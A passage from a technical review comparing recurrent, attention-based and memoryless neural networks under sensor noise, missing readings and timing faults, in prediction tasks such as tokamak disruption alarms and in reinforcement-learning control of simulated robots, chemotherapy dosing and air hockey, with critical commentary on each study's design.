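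A short memory would explain why a gap at the start of the window did not affect the LSTM, while a gap at the end greatly increased its error. If its forget gates stayed near 0.9, only about 0.2% of the earlier content would remain after 60 steps, so losing readings from the start of the window would make little difference. But 60 zeros at the end would replace almost everything in the network's state, and a longer gap could do little more damage. Gupta's results fit this pattern. Losing the last 10% of the window, which is 60 steps or 15 milliseconds, raised the error by 212%, and longer gaps raised it no further.

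The LSTM probably kept its accuracy without the first 60% of the window because it had not been using those readings. Gupta instead suggests that the start of the data covers the period before the plasma settles, which contains little useful information. This explanation can apply only to the first few windows of each run, since a run lasts two to three seconds and has about 48 windows in the test set.

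The Transformer averages its output over all 600 steps before making a prediction, so zeros anywhere in the window can affect the result. This made it more sensitive than the LSTM to a gap at the start. With a gap at the end, it lost less accuracy than the LSTM when the gap was short and about as much when the gap was long.

XGBoost seems to cope best with missing recent readings, but Gupta corrupted its data differently from the other models'. Gupta altered only the statistics most sensitive to a gap (the first value, the last value and the slope) rather than deleting readings and recalculating all of them. If a signal stayed at 10 and its last 60% was then replaced with zeros, its average would fall to 4 and its minimum to 0, but the approximation leaves both unchanged. Gupta describes XGBoost's results for gaps as conservative, so its lead may be partly an artefact of the test.

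Gupta also trained each model only once. The difference between 0% and 212% within one trained LSTM is too large to dismiss, but another LSTM trained from different starting weights might have a longer memory. Small differences between models, such as the errors on clean data of 0.494 for XGBoost and 0.496 for the LSTM, are even less certain.

The overall ranking doesn't show how poorly the LSTM handles a gap at the end. Gupta's robustness score divides each model's clean error by its error under a fault, then averages the result over all faults. The LSTM ranked second with a score of 0.81, ahead of the Transformer and the CNN at 0.76, even though its score for a gap at the end alone would be 0.32.

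### Filling gaps with old values or averages

Gupta compared leaving the zeros in place with two ways of replacing them. Mean-fill inserts the channel's average from the training data, and forward-fill repeats the last valid value until a new one arrives. With half of all values missing at random, the LSTM's error rose 57% when the zeros were left in place but barely changed with forward-fill. The Transformer's error rose 85% with the zeros and fell slightly with forward-fill.

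The old values were accurate enough because they were only slightly out of date. The time steps are a quarter of a millisecond apart. When each value has a 50% chance of being missing, the last valid value is on average one step old, and only about one in a thousand is ten or more steps old. Random dropout is therefore one of the easiest faults to repair if the system knows which values are missing.

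A gap at the end of the window is harder to fill. If the last 10% of the window is missing, the repeated value is 15 milliseconds old by the time of the prediction, but forward-fill still reduced the increase in the LSTM's error from 212% to 1.7%. If the last 20% is missing, the value is 30 milliseconds old, and the LSTM's error increased by 15% even with forward-fill. Forward-fill lost its effectiveness for larger gaps.

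Forward-fill is a form of memory stored outside the network. A Kalman filter for a random walk similarly keeps its last estimate when no reading arrives, because its gain is then zero. But the filter also becomes less certain with each missing reading, whereas forward-fill doesn't mark a repeated value as less reliable than a new one. Gupta recommends training models to distinguish missing channels from real zeros. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues use extra yes-or-no signals for the same purpose.

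The results also suggest why zeros are so harmful. Mean-fill gave different errors from leaving the zeros in place, so zero was not the average value on the networks' scale. A network could therefore treat a missing reading as a real collapse of the current. Still, mean-fill can be worse than zeros. When the last half of the window was missing, it raised the LSTM's error from 1.55 to 1.88 standard deviations.

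### Disruption alarms without a false-alarm rate

Gupta had an alarm sound when the predicted current fell below a set fraction of its mean for that run. The table shows the share of the 50 test runs in which the alarm sounded before the disruption.

| Model | All readings | Last 25% as zeros | Mean-fill | Forward-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
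| CNN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The LSTM's score of zero is also consistent with a short memory. If every window ends in 150 zeros, such a network reaches nearly the same state each time, so its predictions are nearly constant and never drop far below their mean.

With forward-fill, all three networks caught more disruptions than they had with every reading available. This is harder to explain, because repeating an old value adds no information about the plasma. The networks may have raised more alarms overall, both true and false.

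The benchmark can't rule this out because all 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so false alarms couldn't be measured. An alarm that sounded on every run would score 1.00. Gupta also chose each model's threshold on the same test runs to catch as many disruptions as possible.

Gupta concludes that mean-fill harms predictions of the current but helps the alarm, because it stops the zeros from hiding the fall in current. But mean-fill does not restore the missing readings, and an LSTM that relies on the end of the window would have little chance of detecting the fall. When half of all values were missing at random, detection stayed the same or improved for all the networks, which Gupta attributes to false drops in the predicted current. False drops could also explain why mean-fill helps the alarm. Tests on runs without disruptions would settle the question.

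Even with complete data, the average warning came only 12 to 15 milliseconds before the disruption. According to Gupta, a large reactor needs 50 to 100 milliseconds to shut down safely.

### Timing errors in driving data

Delays between sensors are a different problem, because every reading may be accurate but appear at the wrong time. Shrestha and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder*, tested this with networks that identify whether a person, Openpilot, Tesla Autopilot or Cadillac Super Cruise is driving a car. Each network read 32 time steps of 11 signals, including speed, steering angle and whether the driver was pressing the brake.

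To make the networks more robust, the researchers corrupted most of the training batches with the same kinds of fault used in the test, at mild to medium severity. After this training, F1 on clean data was between 0.90 and 0.92, averaged over the four driver types. The table shows the scores at the highest severity.

| Fault | GRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise and slow drift | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.820 |
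| Noise shared by related signals | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.784 |
| Signals shifted in time | 0.437 | 0.431 | 0.461 |
| On/off signals that freeze or flip | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| On/off signals that contradict each other | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.912 |

The choice of network changed the F1 score by at most 0.03, while the kind of fault changed it by about 0.45. Time shifts were by far the worst fault. Even at the lowest severity, they reduced F1 to between 0.50 and 0.53, although the networks had trained on faults of this kind. Shrestha and Papadopoulos's example of a time shift is steering and acceleration messages that arrive one or two frames late.

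They conclude that the networks depend on precise timing between signals. For instance, braking gently before a bend and braking in the bend may differ only in the order of events. In such cases, past readings help only if the network receives them in the right order.

The data for Openpilot, Autopilot and Super Cruise came from separate datasets, recorded in different cars, so the networks may have learned to recognise a recording system, perhaps from a constant delay between two of its signals, instead of a driving style. Shifting the signals would hide that clue too. Testing several driving systems in the same car could distinguish between the two explanations.

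The study had no memoryless model for comparison, but Shrestha and Papadopoulos cite earlier work by Girma and colleagues on identifying individual drivers. In that work, an LSTM's accuracy stayed above 88% with noisy data, while a random forest, a decision tree and a fully connected network all fell below 40%. This is the opposite of the Glucosym result, but Girma and colleagues added noise to a random subset of the data, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

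### Isolated spikes in a wrist sensor

Que, Breschi and Wang (2026), in *Hybrid Physics-AI Framework of Body Center of Mass Dynamics from Wrist-Worn Sensors*, compared an LSTM with a fully connected network that had no temporal context. Both estimated the acceleration of the body's centre of mass from a motion sensor on the wrist. Ten volunteers walked in several ways, climbed stairs, sat down and stood up.

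The fully connected network and the LSTM were both trained on clean data and were about equally accurate on it. The researchers then added either Gaussian noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of sudden, isolated errors. Gaussian noise gradually reduced the accuracy of both networks. Salt-and-pepper noise reduced the fully connected network's accuracy more than the LSTM's.

Que and colleagues suggest that the LSTM can use neighbouring readings when one is wrong. A low-gain filter has the same advantage. But in Yeo's experiment, a spike in the input changed the output of an LSTM trained on clean data by more than the size of the spike.

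The tasks may explain the difference. The Mackey-Glass equation determines the next value exactly, so a network can improve its forecasts by responding to tiny changes in its input. Readings from a wrist sensor, even a perfect one, don't fully determine how the rest of the body moves, so small changes in them are less informative and training may favour a smoother response.

In the same study, the researchers also built a physical model of the arm and body, which has no learned memory and estimates angular acceleration from the difference between successive readings. This model was the most sensitive to Gaussian noise, possibly in part because subtraction amplifies it.

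A fully connected network also became much more robust to spikes when it only had to correct the physical model's estimate. The LSTM coped better than the fully connected network, but memory may not account for the whole difference, because the LSTM had about 600 weights and the fully connected network had about 200.

### A ranking that changed with the dataset

Models that all use memory can also respond very differently to the same faults. In *FUSION*, Qi, Liwang and colleagues (2025) tested how well an LSTM, a Transformer and a liquid neural network (a recurrent network whose state changes in continuous time) predicted demand on computer servers. They removed 30% of the test inputs at random, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and inserted short bursts of extreme values.

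The table shows mean squared errors on an artificial series and on real electricity use, which stood in for server demand.

| Model | Artificial, clean | Artificial, corrupted | Electricity, clean | Electricity, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.119 | 0.983 | 0.0126 | 0.0485 |
| Transformer | 0.467 | 0.781 | 0.0134 | 0.0592 |
| Liquid network | 0.459 | 0.762 | 0.0152 | 0.0467 |

On the artificial series, the LSTM went from the lowest error to the highest when the faults were added, but on the electricity data it was more accurate than the Transformer both with and without them. The real data therefore do not support the conclusion, suggested by the artificial series alone, that LSTMs are fragile and Transformers robust.

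On the clean artificial series, the LSTM's error was a quarter of the Transformer's. The LSTM had evidently learned some pattern that the Transformer had missed, and the faults may have erased that pattern from the data. On the electricity data, the two networks started with similar errors, and the faults made both errors about four times larger.

Qi and colleagues applied all three faults together, so their results do not show which one increased the errors. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a variance of only 0.0025, far below the increase in any of the errors. The missing values and bursts probably mattered more, unless the networks amplified the noise as Yeo's LSTM did. A simple test would have been to forward-fill the missing values alone.

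### How to isolate the effect of memory

In the pancreas study, the LSTM differed from the MLP in both its architecture and the amount of history it received. Two more networks would separate these differences:

| | Current reading only | Six readings |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | Tested | Not tested |
| LSTM | Not tested | Tested |

Comparing the two MLPs would show the effect of a longer window within the same architecture. Comparing the two networks that receive six readings would show whether a recurrent state handles the same history better than a plain list. The weather study compares windows within one architecture, but it has no version that receives only the latest reading.

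The training data matter just as much. Take the earlier example of a linear model that estimates a quantity with mean zero and variance 1, but let the model use up to six readings while the quantity stays constant. With clean data, any six weights that add up to 1 give a perfect answer. Noise of variance 1 then reveals large differences between models that looked identical:

| Model | Error on clean readings | Error on noisy readings |
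|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data, latest reading only | 0 | 1 |
| Trained on clean data, equal weights on six readings | 0 | 0.17 |
| Trained on clean data, twice the latest reading minus the one before | 0 | 5 |
| Trained on noisy data, latest reading only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Trained on noisy data, six readings | 0.02 | 0.14 |

When a model is trained on clean data, memory can reduce its error to a sixth or multiply it by five, depending on which of the equally good solutions training finds. Repeating the training many times would show how often each occurs. Training on noisy data removes this ambiguity, so comparing the last two rows shows how much the extra readings can help.

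None of these studies compared networks with and without memory when both were trained on corrupted data. Shrestha and Papadopoulos trained their networks on corrupted data but had no memoryless model. The pancreas and wrist studies compared networks with and without a recurrent state but trained them without the added noise.

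## Control policies with unreliable sensors

In control, an action based on a bad reading changes what the sensors measure next. If a glucose monitor reads too high and the pump delivers extra insulin, the wearer's glucose falls, and the next readings will show that fall even if the sensor has recovered. A program that only predicts glucose would not cause this fall, because it doesn't act on its readings.

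### How control differs from prediction

Researchers call a rule that turns readings into actions a policy. For a simple example, take the random walk from filtering theory and let a memoryless policy try to hold it at zero by adding an action u after each reading:

- True quantity: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ
- Reading: yₜ = xₜ + vₜ
- Action: uₜ = −kyₜ

Suppose the quantity is at zero, k is 0.5 and one reading is 40 units too high. The policy pushes the true quantity to 20 units below zero. If the later readings are accurate, the policy halves this displacement at each step, to 10 units and then 5. The policy has no memory, but the bad reading has a lasting effect because the quantity itself has moved.

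For the same reason, a policy may not need memory to cope with noise. The long-run variance of x is

(k²r + q) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the variance is 1.01 if the policy corrects fully for every reading (k = 1), but only 0.105 if k equals the Kalman gain, 0.095. A policy with a complete Kalman filter does no better, because after each correction its best forecast of the next value is always zero, so it doesn't need past readings. When the task was to estimate this random walk rather than control it, leaving out memory made the error variance ten times larger.

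A control policy can rely on the current reading alone only if that reading shows everything that matters and each action takes full effect before the next reading. One reading of a puck's position doesn't show how fast the puck is moving. Insulin takes hours to act, so a dosing program has to keep track of recent doses.

A policy's mistakes can also take it into situations that its training data did not cover. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy for Robot Air Hockey*, saw this with a simulated robot arm that defends a goal. They trained a small policy to copy the actions in recordings of a larger policy's play. When the small policy played by itself, it saved only 67.1% of shots, even with the puck visible throughout.

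The researchers then let small policies play, recorded the situations they got into, and added the larger policy's choice of action in each situation to the training data. The retrained policy saved 98.7%.

### Seven architectures on four simulated robots

Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning. A policy acts in a simulation, receives a numerical reward at each step, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total reward, called the return. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

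Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used PPO to train policies for four simulated walking and running robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They compared seven architectures:

| Policy | Use of past readings |
|---|---|
| MLP | None |
| GRU | Gated hidden state |
| LRU | Linear hidden state |
| LinOSS | Linear hidden state made of position-like and velocity-like pairs |
| Transformer | Window, with all sensors processed together |
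| Gated Transformer-XL | Attention, plus a gated memory of earlier steps |
| UniTS | Window, with attention over time applied to each sensor separately |

The researchers trained each policy for one million steps and repeated the training with eight random seeds, both with all sensors working and with sensors that failed at random. The policies tested under sensor failures had therefore also trained under them.

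When all sensors worked, the memoryless MLP often had the highest return. Each observation in these simulations contains enough information to choose a good action, so memory mostly made the policies harder to train. On HalfCheetah, however, the Transformer had the highest return, and the GRU and LRU also did well.

Every policy got worse when sensors failed, and the MLP lost the most on average. The Transformer had the highest median return on all four robots. The GRU, LRU, LinOSS and Gated Transformer-XL rarely beat the MLP, and only by a small margin when they did. More often, they had more episodes with very low returns. UniTS did poorly in every setting, possibly because it combines information from different sensors too late.

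The researchers conclude that sequence models substantially improve robustness under sensor dropout, but in their results only the plain Transformer did so consistently. They also pooled episodes from all eight training runs before calculating confidence intervals, so the intervals may understate how much the results vary between runs.

Vogt-Lowell and colleagues argue that recurrent updates work best with a regular stream of inputs, while attention can skip gaps and directly use whichever past readings are available. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The policies received a signal showing which readings were real, so a gated network could in principle have learned to skip gaps too. The Gated Transformer-XL was not robust, even though it also uses attention.

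### How long the failures lasted

Sensors in this simulation fail individually and in groups that share hardware, so a reading arrives only if both the sensor and its group are working.

The probabilities given by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues imply that about 61% of readings arrive. They also imply that a failed group has about a 90% chance of recovering at each step, so a group outage lasts only about 1.1 steps on average, even though the paper describes these failures as temporally persistent.

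Group failures this short resemble scattered missing values more than a cable that stays broken. Longer gaps must come mainly from individual sensor failures, or from groups that fail again soon after recovering. In Gupta's tokamak tests, repeating the last valid value repaired nearly all the damage from scattered gaps. A useful comparison would be an MLP that receives a failed sensor's last valid value instead of a zero.

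The researchers also proved a bound on how much reward a policy loses through missing readings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total loss is at most

L/(1 − γ) × Σ(1 − πᵢ)hᵢ + C√(2τ ln(2/δ)/(1 − γ²)) + (4/3)Cτ ln(2/δ)

- γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight.
- πᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works, and hᵢ is the typical size of its reading.
- L measures how strongly a change in the readings can alter the action and, through it, the future reward.
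- C is the largest possible loss from one step.
- τ measures how many steps the failure process takes to "forget" its current state.

The first term limits the average loss, and the other two allow for the loss being higher than average by chance. Persistence affects the bound only through τ. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to about 24C when τ is 1 and 110C when τ is 10. But the total loss can never exceed C/(1 − γ), which is 100C, so the bound gives no useful information once τ is above about 9.

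The first term is the same whether a sensor that works 61% of the time fails for one step at a time or for a hundred. It also counts the full size of every missing reading, as if the policy couldn't fill the gap from memory. The bound shows why a policy that responds smoothly to its inputs is safer, but it can't explain why the Transformer did better than the GRU.

### Earlier successes with recurrent memory

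Meng, Gorbet and Kulić (2021) got much better results from recurrence in *Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*. They started from TD3, a method that stores past experience and reuses it many times. TD3 trains a policy and two critics, which are networks that estimate future reward, and uses the lower of the critics' estimates.

Their version, LSTM-TD3, passes up to five past observations and actions through an LSTM and processes the current observation in a separate layer. They compared it with ordinary TD3 and with TD3 given a plain window of past observations. The table shows each method's highest average return, using four seeds. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and "blackouts" means all readings become zero in a random 20% of steps.

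| Task | No memory | Plain window | LSTM-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, no faults | 2,434 | 2,290 | 2,575 |
| Ant, noise | 1,166 | 1,520 | 1,966 |
| Ant, blackouts | 654 | 1,390 | 2,037 |
| Hopper, noise | 644 | 962 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, blackouts | 82 | 1,560 | 848 |
| Double pendulum, noise | 470 | 2,005 | 1,953 |

The experiments covered six tasks, each with noise, blackouts or a 10% chance of losing each reading. In all 18 combinations, both kinds of memory beat TD3 without memory. LSTM-TD3 usually did better than TD3 with a plain window of past readings, but with only four seeds, some of the differences between the two are uncertain. The reported scores are the highest returns reached, so they don't show whether performance collapsed later in training.

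Memory helped even when training included no faults. Meng and colleagues trained policies on the Ant robot with perfect sensors and then added faults. Every method got worse, but LSTM-TD3 kept the highest returns. When they removed LSTM-TD3's separate layer for the current observation and joined the raw observation to the LSTM's output, LSTM-TD3's return with perfect sensors fell from 2,575 to 1,511. A recurrent policy's weak results may therefore come from the design of the surrounding network rather than from the memory itself.

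With blackouts in 10% of steps, a history of five steps still worked well on Ant, while a history of three did much worse. With blackouts in half of all steps, every history length failed. Yet a policy that sees the current observation and five past ones would still have at least one real observation in 63 of every 64 steps, on average. The policies probably failed because they could not learn to use such irregular histories, rather than because they had no information.

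*Recurrent Value Functions* takes a different approach and puts memory only in the critic. Thodoroff, Anand and colleagues (2019) smoothed the critic's estimates of future reward over time:

new estimate = β × current value + (1 − β) × previous estimate

Here β acts as a gain, and a network learns to adjust it to the situation. On Hopper, β rose when the robot was landing or taking off and fell while it was in the air. The critic is needed only during training, so the trained policy still acts on the current reading alone.

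In tests on several simulated robots with 20 seeds, PPO with the smoothed critic did much better than standard PPO on every task when the sensors were noisy. It also beat PPO with an LSTM, with and without noise. This suggests that much of the harm from noise comes from disrupted training, and that memory can help during training even if the policy itself has none. The size of the noise is unclear, because the paper gives the second parameter of the normal distribution as 1 in the text and 0.1 in a caption.

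### Chemotherapy with a hidden cell count

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (Kiram, Youkana and colleagues, 2026) tests memory on a task where the current reading leaves out something important. A policy chooses drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. The simulation tracks normal cells, tumour cells, immune cells and the drug concentration in the blood. Treatment ends in failure if the normal cells fall below 70% of their initial number.

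In the harder version, the policy doesn't receive the number of normal cells. Each of the other three readings contains a random error proportional to the reading's size, and random disturbances affect the patient's condition. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the return across ten seeds.

| Policy | Everything visible | Hidden cell count and noise |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with LSTM | 389 ± 5 | 380 ± 12 |
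| PPO with LSTM | Not tested | 308 ± 37 |
| TD3, no memory | 368 ± 7 | −50 ± 252 |
| SAC, no memory | 348 ± 4 | −154 ± 220 |

With SAC, another method that reuses stored experience, memory made little difference when everything was visible. When the cell count was hidden and noise was added, the policies without memory became much worse on average and much less consistent between seeds.

However, the LSTM in the best policy also received past rewards, and these reveal the hidden variable. The reward at each step is

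(normal cells / initial normal cells) − (tumour cells / initial tumour cells) − dose

If the tumour is at half its initial size, the dose is 0.2 and the reward is 0.1, then the normal cells must be at 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, or 80% of their initial number. A doctor who could not count the normal cells could not calculate this reward. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the extra input rather than from memory.

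Access to past rewards probably doesn't account for all of the advantage of policies with memory. PPO with an LSTM also did far better than the policies without memory, and its standard implementation gives the LSTM observations but not past rewards. Kiram and colleagues hid the normal cell count and added noise at the same time, so their results do not show whether memory helped by averaging out the noise or by tracking the hidden count. A test with noise but a visible count would separate the two explanations.

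### Memory compared with noise in training

In a bachelor's thesis from Delft, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) compared models with and without memory after training both on noisy readings, a comparison missing from the prediction studies. Rodić trained four versions of PPO: standard, with an LSTM, with noise added during training, and with both. Each had five seeds and 100,000 training steps.

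The tasks were CartPole, where a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and a motorway driving simulation. Rodić then tested every policy with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation ranged from 0 to 0.5. The table shows approximate returns on the driving task at the highest noise level.

| | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10 | Just over 18 |
| LSTM | 14 | Slightly higher than without memory |

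Training with noise raised the return by about 8 points, while memory raised it by about 4. Once the policy had trained with noise, adding memory made little difference.

Memory also hurt performance when the noise was weak. On CartPole, the recurrent policy's return was lower than the standard policy's by 229 points without noise and by 259 points at a noise level of 0.2. It was higher only at 0.4 and 0.5, by 121 and 132 points. On the driving task, the recurrent policy did worse at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 but better at 0.3 and above.

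On CartPole, the recurrent policy's return was about 270 without noise and about 290 at the highest noise level, while the standard policy's fell from nearly 500 to about 160. This resembles the pattern that filtering theory predicts, where more noise makes memory more useful, but the recurrent policy did poorly even without noise. CartPole's readings include the speeds of the cart and pole, so a policy can succeed without memory. The recurrent network could have scored 500 by learning to ignore its memory, so its low return without noise was probably due to poor training.

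The thesis also measures robustness by averaging each policy's return over all noise levels and dividing by its return without noise. On CartPole, the recurrent policy scores best on this measure, although its average return over the six noise levels is about 91 points lower than the standard policy's. Like relative degradation, this measure favours a policy that has a low return without noise.

The LSTM had only ten units, and the recurrent and standard policies used different training settings. The thesis gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, and its results and conclusion differ on which version was the most robust. The comparison has the right design, but a larger study needs to confirm its numbers.

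Training can prepare a policy for missing sensors. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) randomly drop some sensors during training, which they propose as an alternative to reconstructing the missing values from past readings.

### A hidden puck in air hockey

In the air-hockey study, memory is essential. The policy receives the puck's position for 100 milliseconds, or five readings, before the puck disappears from view for up to 400 milliseconds. Fan and Obst included pairs of shots in which the puck reaches almost the same point from different directions and then heads for opposite sides of the goal. When the puck disappears, a memoryless policy has identical inputs for both shots, so it must respond to both in the same way.

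The larger policy, or teacher, was a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. When the researchers erased its hidden state at the start of a 400-millisecond blackout, the share of shots it saved fell from 96.0% to 50.2%.

They then trained several small policies to copy the teacher, with five seeds each. The simplest recurrent one had 64 memory units with a linear update. Each unit lost a fixed fraction of its content at every step, and the networks before and after the memory were nonlinear. With exact puck positions and a 400-millisecond blackout, the results were:

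| Policy | Shots saved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 44.4% |
| Window of ten readings | 86.0% |
| Linear memory | 98.3% |
| GRU | 97.8% |

The window covers only about 200 milliseconds, so by the end of the blackout it contains no real puck positions. The policy with the window still did much better than the one with no memory, possibly because the arm had already started moving to the correct side. The arm's position would then preserve information that the window had lost, just as the controlled random walk preserved the effect of a bad reading.

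Fan and Obst next added independent Gaussian noise to the visible puck positions without retraining the policies. The table shows the percentage of 225 new shots saved.

| Policy | No noise, no blackout | 5 mm noise, no blackout | No noise, 400 ms blackout | 5 mm noise, 400 ms blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear memory | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Linear memory with a small nonlinear part | 98.5 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 94.5 |
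| GRU | 99.4 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 92.9 |
| Teacher | 99.1 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 |

The linear memory was clearly better than the GRU only when noise and a blackout occurred together. The difference was 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 9.0.

Noise matters more during a blackout because the policy must estimate the puck's speed from a few noisy positions and project its path forward. Suppose the puck slides in a straight line and the noise is 5 mm. Projecting the last two positions 400 milliseconds ahead gives a typical error of 145 mm. Fitting a line through all five positions reduces this to 35 mm. Both methods use memory and are exact when the positions are exact, so training without noise gives little reason to prefer the line fit.

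The GRU may have learned something closer to the first method, or noise may have disturbed its gates. The linear memory has no gates, and its rates of forgetting are fixed after training, so noise can't change them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and Fan and Obst do not claim to know.

A hidden puck also suits a linear memory unusually well because it moves at nearly constant speed except when it hits a wall. This is close to the nearly deterministic case in which theory supports linear memory. The researchers expect nonlinear memory to be necessary when the hidden object can change its behaviour, for example if an opponent hits the puck while it's out of sight. They did not test correlated or biased tracking errors.

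### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Training method | Faults in the test | Same faults in training? | Recurrent policy compared with no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | PPO | Missing sensors | Yes | Rarely better |
| Meng and colleagues | TD3 | Noise or missing readings | Yes, except in one test | Better |
| Kiram and colleagues | TD3 and PPO | Noise and a hidden variable | Yes | Much better |
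| Rodić | PPO | Noise | In half of the policies | Better only with strong noise |
| Fan and Obst | Copying a teacher | Blackouts | Yes | Much better |

The type of fault explains part of the pattern. Memory helped most when the current reading lacked something the policy needed, such as the puck's direction. In the test with seven architectures, about 61% of readings arrived at any moment, and a walking robot's sensors partly duplicate one another, so an MLP could often act reasonably on the readings it received. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Transformer still extracted useful information from past readings that the GRU did not.

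The GRU trained with the same failures as the Transformer, so lack of exposure to them does not explain its weakness either. Exposure may matter more for the noise results in Delft and in air hockey, where the recurrent policies that lost accuracy had trained without noise.

The training method is a more likely explanation. PPO learns only from experience the current policy has just collected, and discards it after a few passes. TD3 can reuse the same experience many times, which gives a recurrent network more chances to learn what to remember. But the training method alone doesn't explain the results, because recurrent PPO did poorly in three of these studies but well on the chemotherapy task.

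How well a recurrent policy performs also depends on how it is implemented. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) found that nearly every earlier study had built its recurrent policies differently. Learning suffered when the policy and the critic shared one recurrent network. Results also depended on the training method, the length of the history and whether the network received past rewards. With good choices, recurrent policies beat more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. The chemotherapy study used this design.

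More memory is not necessarily better. The GRU in the seven-architecture test had four layers of 128 units, while the one in air hockey had one layer of 64. The LRU started training with retention factors between 0.9 and 0.999 per step, or half-lives of about 7 to 700 steps. Training can shorten these half-lives, but they are a poor starting point for bridging group outages that last about one step.

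*MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) suggests that recurrent policies need direct training in how to fill in missing observations. Noronha and Liang first trained a recurrent memory on expert demonstrations with some observations removed, teaching it both to reconstruct the observations and to support the right actions. On ten robot-arm tasks with half of all observations missing, policies using this memory kept 65% to 80% of their best performance. The comparison policies, including ordinary recurrent ones, kept 10% to 30%.

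The air-hockey method could also test whether training is the problem for the walking robots. Researchers could train a GRU to copy the successful Transformer under the same sensor failures, correcting the GRU's actions in the situations it reaches. If the GRU then matched the Transformer, its earlier weakness would have come from PPO training rather than the limits of a recurrent state.

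## What one bad reading does to a trained memory

A policy can earn a high average return and still depend on readings that no longer matter. Researchers can detect this by changing one past observation and checking whether later decisions change:

1. Record an episode, including the policy's decision at every step.
2. Alter one observation, for example by adding noise.
3. Run the policy over the recording again, leaving every other observation as it was.
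4. Compare the two sets of decisions.

When a recorded episode is replayed with one observation altered, a memoryless policy can act differently only at that step. If a policy with memory still acts differently fifty steps later, the altered observation must have affected that action through memory. This doesn't follow in a live episode, where one changed action can alter every later reading. Average return also hides the effect, because ordinary tests contain few bad observations and the return doesn't show which observations led to which action.

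### Games with and without hidden information

*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to policies that play simple video games. The collection has ten base games, each with three difficulty levels. Every game has a fully observed version, where the current image should show everything the policy needs, and a partly observed version that hides some of it. In BattleShip, for example, the policy fires at squares on a grid to find ships. The full version shows all earlier hits and misses, while the partial version shows only the mark under the cursor, so the policy has to remember the others.

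The experiment covered seven memory architectures, including a GRU, an LRU and a Transformer, each trained with five seeds. Each network had a direct path around the memory, so it could learn to use only the current image when that was enough.

They then separated two effects that a single return mixes together. If J is the average return, the measures are:

- Observability Gap = J(memory, full version) − J(memory, partial version)
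- Memory Bias = J(memory, full version) − J(no memory, full version)

The gap measures how much worse a policy does when it has to infer hidden information. The bias is the change in return from adding memory when the policy shouldn't need it. The table shows both measures for the easy level of BattleShip. The MinGRU is a simplified GRU, and the Gated Delta Net is a recurrent network whose state is a matrix.

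| Policy | Full version | Partial version | Gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.70 | 0.20 | | |
| LRU | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Gated Delta Net | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.28 |

Memory helps in the partial version, where even the weakest of these three networks doubles the return achieved without memory. In the full version, the LRU loses almost nothing, while the Gated Delta Net loses 0.28.

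Across all games, the MinGRU and the Gated Delta Net had nearly the same return in the partial versions, 0.471 and 0.469. The Gated Delta Net's gap was 0.090 smaller, but its bias was 0.091 more negative. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the Gated Delta Net is better at recovering hidden information but harder to train. The smaller gap is weak evidence of better recovery, because a policy that fails equally badly in both versions has a gap of zero. Relative degradation has the same flaw.

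### How large the penalty is

The Memory Bias, averaged over all games, was negative for all seven architectures, but it varied widely between games. The LRU's penalty comes entirely from Tetris, where its returns were close to the minimum of −1, while the memoryless network's were between −0.57 and −0.21. Over the other nine games, the LRU's average return in the full versions was about 0.02 higher than the memoryless network's, while the MinGRU's was still about 0.06 lower.

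At each difficulty level in Tetris, the memoryless network's scores have the same mean and standard deviation whether or not it can see the blocks already in place. Either it learned nothing from those blocks or the published scores contain an error.

Memory helped in NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with Gaussian noise in the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. At the hardest level of the full version, all seven architectures with memory scored between 0.86 and 0.97, compared with 0.70 without memory. If the noise affects what the policy sees, filtering theory predicts this benefit, because the current image alone would not be sufficient, even though the game is classed as fully observed.

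### Weight on irrelevant images

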